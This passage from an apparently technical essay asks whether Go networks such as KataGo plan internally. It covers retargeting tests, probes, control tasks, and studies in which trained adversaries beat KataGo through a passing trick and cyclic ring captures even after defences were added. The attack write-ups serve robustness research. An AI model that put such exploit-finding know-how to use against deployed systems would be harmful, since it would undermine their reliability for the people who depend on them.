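Even losing to a normal opponent is an unreliable measure of bad play. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) tested several hard-coded policies against KataGo. One policy, Edge, plays random legal moves on the outermost ring of the board that still has room. Playing White, it won 45% of its games against what was then the strongest KataGo network when that network chose moves without search. An older network, from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training, lost every game to Edge and to a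 policy that played uniformly random moves. KataGo still gained more points than Edge on average, and the simple policies usually won because of komi. None of the policies worked well once the stronger network searched with at least 4 visits per move. In a retargeting test that measured success by lost games, the same terrible moves could therefore pass against one opponent and fail against another.

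### Reversed scores and value estimates

Reversing the sign of every score in the policy head is another shortcut, and unlike a fixed list it responds to the position. It needs a mask that removes illegal moves. *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* explains that Leela Zero, an open-source replication of AlphaGo Zero, scores every point on the board, even those that already hold stones. Training pushes the scores of occupied points down, so a reversal without a mask would tend to choose them. The mask also has to match the rules used in training. David Wu, KataGo's creator, notes in a comment on that post that Leela Zero's rules allow a player to capture two or more of her own stones. Many human rule sets forbid this, so a mask based on them could remove the worst move on the board.

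Training only weakly pushes the policy head to rank the remaining bad moves correctly, as an example in KataGo's documentation illustrates. The search assigns 60% to move A, 36% to B, 3% to C and 1% to D. A policy head that gives C 1%, D 2% and some irrelevant move 3% is penalized only slightly. By the loss formula, the loss rises by about 0.05 if A and B shrink in proportion, compared with about 0.12 if the probabilities of A and B are swapped.

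KataGo's newer networks partly correct this. They have an extra output that learns to predict a softened target, made by raising each of the search's probabilities to the power 1/4 and rescaling them to add up to 1. In the example, D goes from 1% to 11%, so its rank matters more. But the targets for moves the search never tried are still zero, so those moves remain unranked.

The network's ranking of moves is still partly meaningful near the bottom. KataGo's documentation shows a position where the network gave the correct move a probability of only 0.008%, which was still higher than for almost any other move. It describes the obviously bad moves below this level as first-line moves, moves inside the player's own safe territory and moves that threaten nothing. A reversed KataGo would probably choose among these, so it might play much like the corner policy. It would also be unlikely to distinguish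 a harmless stone inside its own territory from one that kills the group.

A program can use the value head to find such fatal moves. It plays each legal move $a$ on a separate copy of the board and runs the network on the resulting position $s_a$. It is then the opponent's turn, so $v(s_a)$ estimates the opponent's chances, and the program picks the move with the highest $v(s_a)$, which leaves the player making it with the lowest estimated chances. In the late position, the value head's output would very likely reflect that a large group with one eye and no room is dead, so the program would fill the eye and score close to 1.

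This requires no change to the network's weights, but it takes one forward pass per legal move, up to 361 on an empty board. It is a search one move deep, run outside the network. Success shows that the network evaluates positions well, but leaves open whether the policy head looks ahead within a pass when it chooses a move. AutoGo, a Go program on the web, already does part of this in its teaching mode, which shows the value network's estimate for the position after each top move.

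One-move search of this kind can also improve ordinary play. *mini-max with Policy and Value network* (Yamashita, 2017) reports a test by the developer of the Go program HiraBot, who compared the policy network's first choice with a search over its top eight moves. The search won 558 games and lost 442 at a depth setting of 1, and won 520 and lost 20 at a depth of 6. A retargeting test that lets an outside program try out moves would partly measure this improvement from search.

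The value head cannot rank moves well in a game that is already lost, because $v(s_a)$ is close to 1 after every move. It can also be badly wrong about positions unlike those in its training games, and looking for the worst move often leads to such positions.

### How much success should change someone's mind

A success multiplies the odds that a network plans by the success rate of planners divided by that of networks that don't plan. All the probabilities that follow are invented. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that a certain network plans. With a lenient target, 90% of planners succeed and so do 80% of networks that don't plan. Success then raises the 30% only to

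$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.9}{0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.8} \approx 0.33$$

Even if every planner passed the test, the result would be 35%, because trivial policies pass 80% of the time. Improving the method of editing planners can't lower that rate.

With a stricter target, 60% of planners pass and 5% of the others do. The same calculation then gives a probability of about 84% that a network that passes is a planner. Fewer planners pass than before, partly because planners could also pass by using a fixed list, which no longer works, but the test is far more informative.

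Removing only the best-known shortcuts may not be enough. The 80% success rate among networks that don't plan could arise if half of them can succeed with a fixed list, 40% of the rest with reversed scores, and a third of those still left by other means, since $1 - 0.5 \times 0.6 \times 0.667 \approx 0.8$. Ruling out the fixed list and reversed scores would lower that rate to about 33%. If 60% of planners succeed, a success would then raise the probability that a network plans from 30% to about 44%. Most of the further increase to 84% would have to come from finding shortcuts that nobody had thought of beforehand.

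### An adversary that won by inducing a pass

A case from Go shows how training finds such shortcuts. Wang and colleagues trained an adversary network solely to beat KataGo. The adversary started from random weights and played against a fixed copy of KataGo that chose its moves without search. Without search, KataGo plays at about the level of a top-100 European player. The adversary searched with 600 visits per move and used KataGo's own policy head to predict KataGo's replies.

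The resulting adversary won 99.9% of its games. Its training took 20.4 days of computing on a V100 graphics processor, 0.13% of what KataGo's training had needed. It was not good at Go, and human amateurs could beat it.

The adversary secured a small territory in one corner and scattered weak stones over the rest of the board, where KataGo was far ahead. KataGo could easily have captured most of those stones, but it passed instead, and the adversary then ended the game by passing too. Since the Tromp–Taylor rules treat every stone left on the board as alive, the weak stones kept much of KataGo's territory from counting, while the adversary's corner counted in full.

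KataGo passed and lost in 247 of 250 sampled games. After its final move, its value head always gave it more than a 99.5% chance of winning. Its predicted margin was a win by 134.5 points on average, but it was one move away from losing by about 86. A program that used this value head to choose bad moves would have rated the losing pass as safe.

The adversary met the objective exactly as its training defined it. Wang and colleagues had switched off KataGo's options for human-style scoring, and KataGo had trained on the computer rules more often than on any other rule set. Some Go players may still see the result as a technicality, because human players would have agreed that the scattered stones were dead and removed them before counting.

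The team then modified KataGo so that it could pass only if it had no legal moves outside its own pass-alive territory, which is territory that stays safe even if its owner passes every turn. The adversary lost all 1,000 games against the modified KataGo, which confirms that the early passes had caused its wins. *Pass attack*, a page on the project's website, explains that the change was meant to stop new adversaries from getting stuck on the passing trick.

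Repeating the training produced the cyclic adversary, which lures KataGo into building a ring of stones and then captures the ring. This took 2,223.2 days of computing, about 109 times as much as learning the passing trick. Part of the increase is due to a harder curriculum, in which the new adversary later trained against versions of KataGo that searched.

The restriction on passing also created a weakness. In some positions, called seki, two opposing groups share their last liberties and whichever player moves there first loses her stones, so the right choice is often to pass. The modified KataGo could no longer do that, and another adversary learned to set up these positions. In one example, the unmodified KataGo passed and won by 8.5 points, while the modified one played into the seki and lost by 25.5.

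Later defences also failed. *Iterated adversarial training* describes an adversary that stalled by passing on its first few moves and won 91.5% of its games against a hardened KataGo with 512 visits. A default setting prevented KataGo from passing in reply and winning on komi. Changing that setting defeats the adversary, but according to the page, training with the other setting would probably have produced a different adversary.

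None of these adversaries followed a rule as simple as the corner policy. The passing adversary won with both colours, often by more than 50 points, while Edge and the other hard-coded policies almost never won as Black. A shortcut can therefore be complicated enough to be mistaken for skill. Researchers who design a retargeting test should expect training to find such shortcuts too, and should rerun their checks each time they repair the target.

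### Harder targets

Targets that change with the position rule out the fixed list. Researchers can ask for the worst move and choose test positions in which it lies in many different places. To check this, they can train a model that has only the 361 constants and sees nothing of the stones except a mask for legal moves. If this model averages above 0.2, for example, they replace some of the positions. An ordinary search hardly visits bad moves, so finding the worst one requires a separate search after every legal move. For a position with 250 legal moves and 200 visits for each, this takes about 50,000 forward passes. The heuristic about two-eyed groups also passes this version of the test.

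Weak human play could provide a target that varies with the position and takes less work to produce. KataGo's *Extra Networks* collection includes a network trained to predict the moves of human players of all ranks, and researchers could retarget a strong network towards its predictions for beginners. A corner policy would fail, since beginners rarely open at A1. But a policy can copy beginners' habits without looking ahead, and beginners often play decent moves, so the target measures imitation more than the pursuit of bad results.

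Rotating the board is a quick way to detect some fixed lists. When the position turns by 90 degrees, the worst move turns with it, but a network that defaults to A1 still plays A1. KataGo's usual play can hide this because the program averages the policy head's output over rotated and mirrored copies of the board, so researchers should test one orientation at a time. Rotation doesn't detect lists that treat all four corners alike.

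Trivial policies can get around a rule against playing on the corners and edges, though such a rule seems simpler. It would exclude the outermost line, which contains 72 of the 361 points, and so disable the original list, but the list could start at B2 instead. Edge already moves inwards when the outer ring is full. The rule would also discard real information. In the corner position, the capture at D1 and the mistake at B1 are both on the first line, and a large group's second eye may be there too.

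Trivial whole-game policies are less likely to work when the opponent resists. In the game where both players try to lose, a move that wastes a turn may help the opponent, and a ban on passing removes Black's easy solution. However, the Stockfish objection applies fully to this game, so a planner may fail too.

An alternative is to give the two players different aims. KataGo's collection also has a network for kill-all Go, in which Black begins with 17 to 20 stones, or with the whole first line, and tries to keep the entire board while White tries to make one living group anywhere. The opponent resists, and much ordinary knowledge about life and death remains useful. A contributor made this network by fine-tuning an existing KataGo network and modifying the program. The description doesn't say how little training would have been enough, and the new aim calls for good play, so this doesn't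 test retargeting towards poor moves. A researcher could use the same set-up to measure how much training the switch needs.

### Baselines with the same training budget

Researchers should train the fresh comparison network on the same positions, and for the same number of updates, as the retargeted one. They can also try a much smaller fresh network, because if a six-block network learns the target quickly, a forty-block network's success is unremarkable.

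But a small network may fail for reasons unrelated to planning. The KataGo project warns that one of its six-block networks has too few layers to take in the whole board at once and may be unusually weak with large groups. In the AlphaGo Zero design, the opening convolution and six blocks can carry information at most 13 points, while opposite edges of the board are 18 points apart. If the worst move depends on a group that stretches across the board, a deeper network might learn to find it by heuristics alone, while the small one cannot.

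For a closer comparison, researchers keep the trained network's design but randomise the weights of some or all blocks, then apply the same small correction or new head. If the result is just as good, the trained layers contributed nothing to it. But random layers still pass along where the stones are, so a new head may learn simple rules from them. If the trained network does better, the difference may come from its eye and atari detectors instead of look-ahead, and no baseline with untrained weights can separate those two explanations.

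Testing on held-out positions rules out memorised answers but not a fixed list of moves, which works equally well on new positions. The held-out positions therefore have to be of a different kind from the training positions, as in the test modelled on the rat experiment. KataGo can also be tested on a different board size, because it uses the same weights on many sizes. If the fine-tuned network learned "play at A1, then T1" on a 19 by 19 board, testing it on a 13 by 13 board with large two-eyed groups should reveal this.

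A network that plans could still fail on a new kind of position if retraining it to play poor moves damaged its ability to plan. After months of fine-tuning only on 9 by 9 boards, one of KataGo's networks became very strong at that size but, according to its description, lost the ability to evaluate other sizes accurately. Damage can also produce false successes, since a damaged network plays badly too. To check for damage, researchers could test whether the retrained network still predicts the opponent's strongest replies, which a search for the worst move would require.

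### Control tasks

Fine-tuning can also succeed because it changes the network so much that the network could learn almost anything. Probing has the same problem, because a powerful probe may learn the task on its own instead of reading the answer from the network. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to measure this, using the language model ELMo.

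They trained probes to read each word's part of speech, with 45 possible tags, from ELMo's activations. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. "Cat" might always have tag 17. No rule of grammar predicts these tags, so a probe can succeed only by recognising the word and memorising its tag. The selectivity of a probe is

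$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{real task}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{control task}}$$

A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The two were about equally accurate on the real task, but the larger probe could memorise random tags almost as well as it could predict real ones. Reducing its hidden layer to 10 units lowered its control accuracy to 80.6% and its real-task accuracy by only 0.1 points.

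Hewitt and Liang also found that selectivity can change which layer looks best. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6% against 97.2%), but its selectivity was higher (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer may have scored higher on accuracy because it makes individual words easier to recognise. A Go network's early layers could similarly help a probe that memorises local stone patterns.

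A control task for Go needs an input that recurs, as words do. The location of the opponent's last stone would work, because it can be read from the network's history grids. Researchers would randomly assign a reply to each of the 361 locations, so that the reply to D4 is always Q11, for example, and leave out positions where the assigned reply is illegal. They could train a probe to predict the assigned reply, or fine-tune the policy head to play it, and compare the result with that on the real task. *Probing LLMs for Joint Encoding of Linguistic Categories* (2023) stopped training on its control task after the same number of updates as on the real one, and a Go experiment should do the same.

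Suppose, with invented numbers, that a correction to every layer can make a network choose the worst move in 85% of positions, or the assigned reply in 80%. Its selectivity, the difference between the two, is 5 points, and it has enough freedom to memorise its answers. If a smaller correction reaches 60% and 10%, its selectivity is 50 points, and its success depends more on something specific to the real target.

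A trivial policy could still have high selectivity. If researchers can change only the 361 constants, a network can learn the corner policy perfectly but cannot learn replies that depend on the opponent's last stone. The corner policy would therefore have very high selectivity on a test set where corner moves count as successes. Control tasks show when the allowed changes are too powerful, but researchers also need position-dependent targets to show when a target is too easy.

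Two papers criticize the control task itself. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that a lookup table with no learned parameters can solve it nearly perfectly by returning the tag each word had in the training data. For the Go version, a table of 361 replies would be enough. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) challenges the assumption that control accuracy depends only on the probe. When its experiments replaced the trained language model with a random one, control accuracy dropped substantially, so the trained activations had also been helping to predict the random tags. A Go network that represents the last move clearly would likewise raise the control score, making a probe or correction look less selective than it is. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still presents control tasks and the same formula as a way to judge probes.

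### Outcomes and remaining explanations

In the outcomes below, the altered network is assumed to choose each move in a single forward pass, except where an outside program tries out the moves.

| Outcome | Explanations left standing |
|---|---|
| The network plays poor moves, with no check against trivial policies | Fixed list, reversed scores, damage, new heuristics, redirected look-ahead or internal search |
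| It finds the worst moves, but a fresh network learns to do so equally fast | A target that is easy to learn, whether or not the original network plans |
| It finds the worst moves and learns random replies equally well | A change large enough to memorise answers, or a real redirection that this change cannot reveal |
| It finds the worst moves only in the kinds of position used for retraining | Heuristics for those kinds, or look-ahead that retraining damaged elsewhere |
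| It finds the worst moves in new kinds of position, and every baseline fails | Existing Go features reused by new heuristics, redirected look-ahead, or redirected internal search |
| An outside program finds the worst moves by reading the value head after each legal move | Accurate evaluation combined with a one-move outside search |
| The network cannot find the worst moves after any small change | Heuristics only, planning without a goal slot, or an unsuitable method of retargeting |

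## Strength and blunders without outside search

Researchers can study a network's ordinary play without altering the network. Go networks choose strong moves in a single forward pass, but they also miss captures that a beginner would see. On their own, the strong moves don't prove that the networks look ahead, and the missed captures don't rule it out.

### Strength in a single pass

The policy network of the original AlphaGo, DeepMind's 2016 program, first learned to predict expert moves from 28 million positions. *Learning to Play* (2026) gives its accuracy as 57%, compared with 24% for a much faster predictor that used only 3-by-3 patterns. Without search, this network won 11% of its games against Pachi, a strong program that uses Monte Carlo tree search. After further training by self-play, it won 85%, still without search. A network that chooses each move in one pass can therefore beat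 a program that uses search.

Wang and colleagues estimated the strength of the best KataGo network of 2022 without search, partly from rankings on KGS, an online Go server. Bots running a slightly earlier version without search ranked 31st, 32nd and 35th there. European players with similar KGS ranks, from 22nd to 54th, were between 6th and 78th in the European ratings. KGS ranks are rough evidence because people play less seriously there than in tournaments and can play the same bot repeatedly until they find its weaknesses.

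The other estimate uses Elo ratings, in which a player rated $d$ points above an opponent has an expected score of

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

The team started from ELF OpenGo, which had won all 20 of its games against four top professionals, and used a chain of matches between programs to estimate the rating of KataGo without search. The estimate was about 2,738, the level of a weak professional, compared with 3,845 for the best human player at the time. An error anywhere in the chain would shift the figure, but both methods place the network far above ordinary amateurs. Chess networks that use almost no search play at up to human master strength, according to *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026).

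### What outside search adds

With only 8 playouts (search simulations) per move, the same KataGo network gained about 325 Elo points, enough to win roughly 87% of its games against itself without search. With 512 playouts it gained 1,762 points and reached about 4,500, more than 600 points above the best human. Wang and colleagues estimated that it becomes superhuman at around 128 playouts. They calculated these gains from games between KataGo networks, so the gains against people may differ.

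In the HiraBot test that Yamashita reported, search gained 40 Elo points over the policy network's first choice at depth 1, 148 at depth 2, 218 at depth 3, 374 at depths 4 and 5, and 556 at depth 6. One pass of a policy network therefore misses much of what a search several moves deep can find. But a network that followed one short line internally would also gain from a deeper and wider search, so these figures don't show that the network has no look-ahead.

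### KataGo against an exact endgame solver

Elo ratings compare players with one another, and all of them may be making mistakes. *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2025) instead compares the program with perfect play, using an exact solver for endgames in which safe stones divide the remaining fights into small areas that don't affect one another. The solver searches each area separately and calculates each move's incentive, which is how much the move improves the position. If one move's incentive dominates all the others, that move is optimal and the solver needn't search the whole board, even when the full solution runs to more than 60 moves.

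The researchers began with 22 problems from Elwyn Berlekamp and David Wolfe's *Mathematical Go*. White moves first in each and wins by half a point with perfect play, so a small mistake loses the game. A modified set keeps the local values but separates the areas more clearly. Another 126 positions came from perfect games that started from nine of the modified problems, and 371 came from smaller versions of problem C.11. The weak KataGo network had 6 blocks and 96 channels, and the strong one had 18 blocks and 384 channels. The table gives the percentage of correct moves, averaged over five runs.

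| Positions | Weak, no search | Weak, 100 visits | Strong, no search | Strong, 100 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original problems (22) | 40.0% | 43.6% | 58.2% | 73.6% |
| Modified problems (22) | 35.5% | 40.9% | 61.8% | 77.3% |
| Perfect games (126) | 78.4% | 84.0% | 94.3% | 98.3% |
| C.11 subsets (371) | 95.8% | 97.4% | 99.6% | 99.7% |

The strong network without search made a losing move in about 42% of the original problems and 6% of the perfect-game positions. Much of this difference arises because the original and modified problems have only one or two winning moves, while many of the perfect-game positions have between 4 and 10.

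In 345 C.11 positions where one incentive dominated, the strong network always chose a winning move without search, but it found the move with the best incentive only 72.8% of the time. Husna and Müller suggest that KataGo has learned to find any winning move but not the small differences between winning moves. Its training rewards winning, so those differences have little effect on what it learns.

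More search did not always help. The weak network improved steadily, but at 102,400 visits it reached only about 60% on the original and modified problems. The strong network improved at first and then got worse. In problem C.3 the only winning move is K1, but after 25,600 visits almost all of the search went into F11, which loses. In full games against the solver, with 500 visits per move, the strong network kept its win in 90.8% of the games that began from the perfect-game positions.

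### Whether strong play requires look-ahead

A network can't memorise every Go position. Weak professionals read out sequences of moves, so a network of the same strength might do something similar.

But a network can store patterns for parts of the board and combine them, without storing whole positions. The endgame problems, for example, are unlikely to occur in ordinary games, but a network that had learned roughly what each local shape is worth could still pick the one with the largest value. The solver chooses in much the same way when one incentive dominates, although it first has to search each area to find the exact values. A network could have learned approximate values from millions of self-play games, in which the outside search had already done the lookahead.

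With 102,400 visits, the weak network solved about 60% of the hard problems, roughly as many as the strong network solved in one pass. The strong network can't have evaluated 100,000 positions in 18 blocks, so it must work differently. It may replace the large search with better stored values, a few well-chosen lines of look-ahead, or both. The comparison is approximate because each set has only 22 problems, but matching the strength of a large search is not evidence that the network performs one internally.

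Strength can still rule out very simple explanations. The 3-by-3 patterns predicted far fewer expert moves than the AlphaGo network did, so a heuristic account needs larger patterns or a good way of combining small ones. Nobody knows how many patterns professional strength requires, so we can't say that KataGo's network is too small to store them.

### How the cyclic attack works

KataGo's blunders seem to be evidence against internal planning. Wang and colleagues trained the cyclic adversary after blocking the passing trick, and it beats KataGo by capturing a large group that KataGo could easily have saved.

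The adversary first places a small group that looks dead. KataGo surrounds it with stones that eventually join into a ring. The adversary then builds a looser wall around the ring, often over more than 100 moves, while KataGo takes most of the remaining board. Finally, the adversary fills the ring's last liberties and captures it. In one game the team analysed, KataGo could have saved the ring with a simple move until the adversary's move 189, after which no move could save it.

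For most of a game like this, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at over 99%. The estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. The adversary played more than 2,300 games on KGS and ranked around 17 kyu, a novice's level.

The adversary won all 1,000 games against the 2022 network when KataGo used no search, and 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move. The adversary still won 82% of 50 games at one million visits and 72% of 50 at ten million. A Go expert on the team learned the method from the game records and won 14 of 15 games against the strongest KataGo bot then on KGS. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start.

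### Later defences

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with such rings. By May 2023, the original adversary won 5.9% of its games against a new network playing without search, and none of 400 games when the network searched with 1,600 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won again with a slightly different ring.

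In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) attacked later KataGo networks and tried two other defences. One alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it. The other replaced the convolutions with a vision transformer, which lets distant parts of the board exchange information directly within a layer. The table gives the results of adversaries trained against each defence. All of these adversaries used rings.

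| Defending network | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of alternating training | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks require more computation, and each protected well against rings that the network had already encountered. But the new rings differed only in size, position or the shape of the group inside, and a human player would find them no harder to handle. The networks had apparently learned to recognise particular rings rather than the general rule. Another adversary won 91% of its games against the December 2023 network, at 512 visits, without using a ring. It induced KataGo to give away two stones where the rule against repeating positions then stopped it from recapturing.

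### Whether a missed capture rules out look-ahead

A network that fails to see that a ring with one liberty left is about to be captured may still look ahead, even though a beginner can see the threat. KataGo with 4,096 visits looks ahead because programmers wrote its search to do so, and it still lost 97.3% of its games to the adversary.

Wang and colleagues examined how much search KataGo needs to avoid the mistake. They took ten positions from games KataGo had lost, each at the last point where it could still win. With 1,600 visits it chose a losing move in all ten. It found a winning move in two with 5,000 visits, five with 50,000 and eight with 500,000. In five harder positions, from games that KataGo had lost while using a million visits per move, even a billion visits did not help. In six other positions, only three moves lay between KataGo's last chance to save the game and the capture,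 but 5,000 visits were not enough in any of them.

A search can miss something so close because it gives few visits to a move with a low policy probability, especially if the value head rates the ring as safe. Gian-Carlo Pascutto, who wrote the older Go program Leela, posted an ordinary example in the thread that Yamashita started. The policy network gave one black move a probability of 99.9%, and Leela resigned after a brief search. Another move, O16, would have won by half a point.

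The same thing could happen inside a single pass. Suppose a network represents White's next three moves around a black ring but counts 12 liberties for the ring when it has 6. Its lookahead would be correct, but it would rate the ring as safe and play elsewhere. A heuristic network with the same wrong count would also play elsewhere.

KataGo's creator, Wu, has proposed how such a miscount could arise. Convolutions pass information only between neighbouring points, so the network may count liberties by passing a running total from stone to stone. This works for a string that branches like a tree, but in a ring the total can return to its starting point and count the same liberties again. If 20 stones outline a 6-by-6 square with 6 liberties, a total that moves one stone per convolution reaches 6 after 20 convolutions and 12 after 40. Avoiding this would take a more complex method that tracks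 which liberties have been counted. Wu estimates that large, vulnerable rings occur in fewer than 0.1% of normal games, too few for training to favour such a method.

His evidence is that KataGo's misjudgement disappears when he edits a position to break the ring, even if the inner group stays surrounded. He said he was more than 70% confident that this explanation is broadly right, but called the mechanism a hypothesis. The vision transformer's losses show that convolutions can't be the whole explanation. A transformer might still learn a similar faulty count if rings are too rare in its training games. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play training a likely cause.

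Given these blunders, KataGo's network evidently doesn't reliably simulate the next few moves by the exact rules in ring positions. Such a simulation would include the capture of the stones, even if the network misjudged their liberties. The network might still represent future moves approximately, or do so accurately in more familiar fights.

Editing the board, for example by breaking the ring, shows which features of a position affect the output, but not whether they act directly on the choice of move or through a represented sequence of future moves. Wang and colleagues therefore also compared activations in pairs of positions that differed by a stone or two. The ring was complete in one position and broken in the other, but the best moves were the same. A few channels in layer 26 differed strongly across the whole board, and earlier layers had no comparable difference. Training on ring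 positions changed the same channels in a similar way. The team did not alter these channels to see whether KataGo's move changed, so the channels may carry the faulty judgement or merely reflect one made earlier.

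## Reading concepts and future moves from a Go network's activations

Comparing KataGo's activations on broken and unbroken rings showed which channels differ, but not what those channels represent. Researchers have used probes to look for many named Go concepts in activations, but probing for future moves requires more careful controls.

### A linear probe for atari

Take the concept "this stone is in atari". Let $h$ be the 256 activations at the stone's point after some block of the AlphaGo Zero tower. A linear probe computes

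$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

where $w$ is a list of 256 weights, $b$ is a constant and $p$ is the estimated probability that the stone is in atari. To train the probe, researchers record $h$ for stones from many games and use the rules of Go to label each stone $y = 1$ (in atari) or $y = 0$ (not in atari). In the corner position, the stone at C1 has $y = 0$ before Black plays D1 and $y = 1$ afterwards. The researchers leave the network's weights alone and adjust only the probe's 257 numbers to reduce the average of

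$$-\left[\,y \log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)\,\right]$$

They then score the probe on games it wasn't trained on. Accuracy can mislead, because if only 3% of stones are in atari, a probe that always outputs "no" is right 97% of the time. A common alternative is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen stone in atari gets a higher $p$ than a randomly chosen stone that is not. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

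A high score means that a weighted sum of the activations can recover the information, but not that the network worked it out. KataGo's input, as Wu describes it, already marks every stone whose string has one, two or three liberties, so a probe for atari could succeed by reading a copy of the input. AlphaGo Zero's input has no such marks, so its network would have to compute atari from the stones. Either way, a high score doesn't show that the network uses the information to choose a move. A low score is also inconclusive, because the network may store the concept in a form that a weighted sum can't recover.

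### Concepts from players' comments

In *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, Tomlin, He and Klein (2022) collected 9,524 games on the full-sized board, with 458,182 comments in total, from the Go Teaching Ladder, where volunteers reviewed the games of weaker players. They labeled each position by which of 30 Go terms its comment used. They also wrote rules to detect cuts, eyes, walls and ladders directly on the board.

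They probed two networks. One had learned to imitate moves from 228,000 games and played at about 1 kyu, a strong amateur level, on an online server. The other, ELF OpenGo, had learned by self-play. They trained a separate probe on every layer, and on the raw board, and reported the AUC from the best layer.

| Term in the comment | Rough meaning | Imitation network | ELF OpenGo |
|---|---|---|---|
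| Pincer | attack on a stone approaching a corner | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Joseki | standard local sequence | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Ko | repeated capture | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Reading | calculating an upcoming sequence | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Atari | threat to capture | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Sente | initiative | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Up | towards the centre | 0.56 | 0.58 |

Go terms were easier to predict than 60 ordinary words used as a control, and easier to predict from the trained imitation network than from a copy with random weights. Some of the ordinary words also scored well. For example, "opponents" scored 0.85 and 0.89, probably because it tends to appear in comments about particular Go situations.

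Most of the scores in the table depend as much on the comments as on the networks. Atari is easy to detect on the board, but reviewers seldom mention an obvious one, so a probe that detects every atari would still be poor at predicting whether a comment uses the word. Scores for the four patterns, which the team labelled by rule, averaged 0.96 for the imitation network and 0.98 for ELF OpenGo.

The patterns were easiest to read in early layers and the terms in later ones. Tomlin and colleagues suggest that the later layers hold abstractions similar to those players talk about. But the same result could arise because comments often concern the moves that matter in a position, and the later layers are closest to the network's choice of move.

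"Reading" is the term closest to planning, but its score is weak evidence that the networks read ahead. Reviewers probably mention reading most often in complicated fights, and a probe can detect a complicated fight from the stones. The ladder label doesn't require look-ahead either, because it marks a move that extends a string in atari to exactly two liberties, whether or not the ladder would end in capture. Ladders were still the hardest of the four patterns to decode in both networks. The team describes linear probing as a correlational method and makes no claim about what information the networks use.

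A more demanding test would use pairs of boards that differ by one stone. Chen, Deng and Paullada (2026), in *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente*, built 1,000 such pairs, in which the same move gives atari on one board but not on the other. They tested LoGos, a language model that plays Go, on these pairs after training it further on the comments that Tomlin's team had collected. It labelled both boards correctly in only 14.6% of the pairs, and predicted atari on both in 58.1%. It had apparently learned what the stones around an atari look like, but did not reliably count the last liberty. A probe could make the same mistake and still get a high AUC on ordinary positions, where crowded stones and atari tend to occur together. The LoGos results are not evidence about policy networks, but researchers could run the same pairs through one.

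### A territory feature that nobody asked for

Before he built KataGo, David Wu trained networks to predict human moves and documented the experiments in a project called *GoNN*. In one design, the policy head computes 16 extra channels, takes the average and the maximum of each over the whole board, and sends the results to every point. Wu displayed these channels as maps and could interpret most of them. One channel was active in areas the player to move controlled, another in areas the opponent controlled, and a third at ko fights, where the players take turns recapturing a single stone.

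In a later network, Wu found what he called a "rough territory detector". Its map marked a white group in the upper right as dead, although the stones were still on the board. The network was trained only to predict the next move, without final scores. Whether a group is dead depends on how play would continue, so the feature encodes a prediction about future play. But it doesn't specify the moves that would lead to that outcome, and the network could have learned to make the prediction from the shapes of dead groups.

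Wu published pictures of individual positions but no probe score, so readers can't tell how often the territory map is right. Some evidence suggests that the network uses the pooled channels. After a player captures an important ko, it proposes threats all over the board, including in places too far away for its convolutions to reach easily. Early in training, a network without the pooling also had a loss about 0.04 higher. But Wu didn't switch off the territory channel by itself to see which moves changed.

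### Probes and behaviour in Hex

Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) combined probes with tests of play in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*. They studied an AlphaZero-style program for 9 by 9 Hex, using copies saved at 21 stages of training. One of their nine concepts was the bridge, a pair of a player's stones that can be joined through either of two empty cells. If the opponent takes one cell, the player can take the other, so the stones are effectively connected.

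For each concept, the team generated 2,500 boards, some with the pattern and some with its pieces scattered. As a control, they rearranged the cells of every board in the same fixed way, which keeps the information but destroys the geometry of Hex. They then trained a probe on the rearranged boards and subtracted its accuracy from that of the probe trained on the original boards. To test play, they built 100 boards per concept. In a bridge test, the opponent plays in one of the bridge's two empty cells, and the program wins if it answers in the other and loses otherwise.

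By the end of training, the program encoded the bridge and the other connecting patterns and used them to win. Patterns that would win the game at once were easiest to read in the final layers, while those that would matter only later were easiest to read in the middle layers. The tree search began to pass the behavioral tests before the policy network did, and play began to improve before probe accuracy did. The team concludes that the search discovers the concepts first and the network learns them as it is trained to match the search.

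This order fits the way such networks train, but the evidence for it is limited. All the test boards are close to the end of the game, where a short search can find the winning reply without any concept of a bridge. The team also counted each measure as improving once it rose 5% above its baseline, and a test of play may simply reach that threshold sooner than a probe does.

The network may learn only a heuristic, such as answering an attack on a bridge by playing in the other cell. The probes detect the shape on the present board, so they don't show whether the network uses such a heuristic or looks ahead.

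Some concepts had less influence on play. A dead cell cannot affect the result whichever player fills it, so a move there is wasted. The fully trained program still wasted moves in 25% of these tests, although the probes could detect dead cells to some extent. A wasted move may make no difference when the program is winning anyway. Lovering and colleagues didn't alter the activations, so they could not show that a failure to recognise a concept causes the failure to use it.

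### Features without labels

Probes can detect only the concepts that researchers have thought to label. A sparse autoencoder doesn't need labels. It is a second network that learns to express activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, and researchers then work out what each feature responds to. *Playing Dumb* (2026) applies this method to a chess network, with a dictionary of 16,384 features, and *From States to Dynamics* (2026) applies it to an Othello network.

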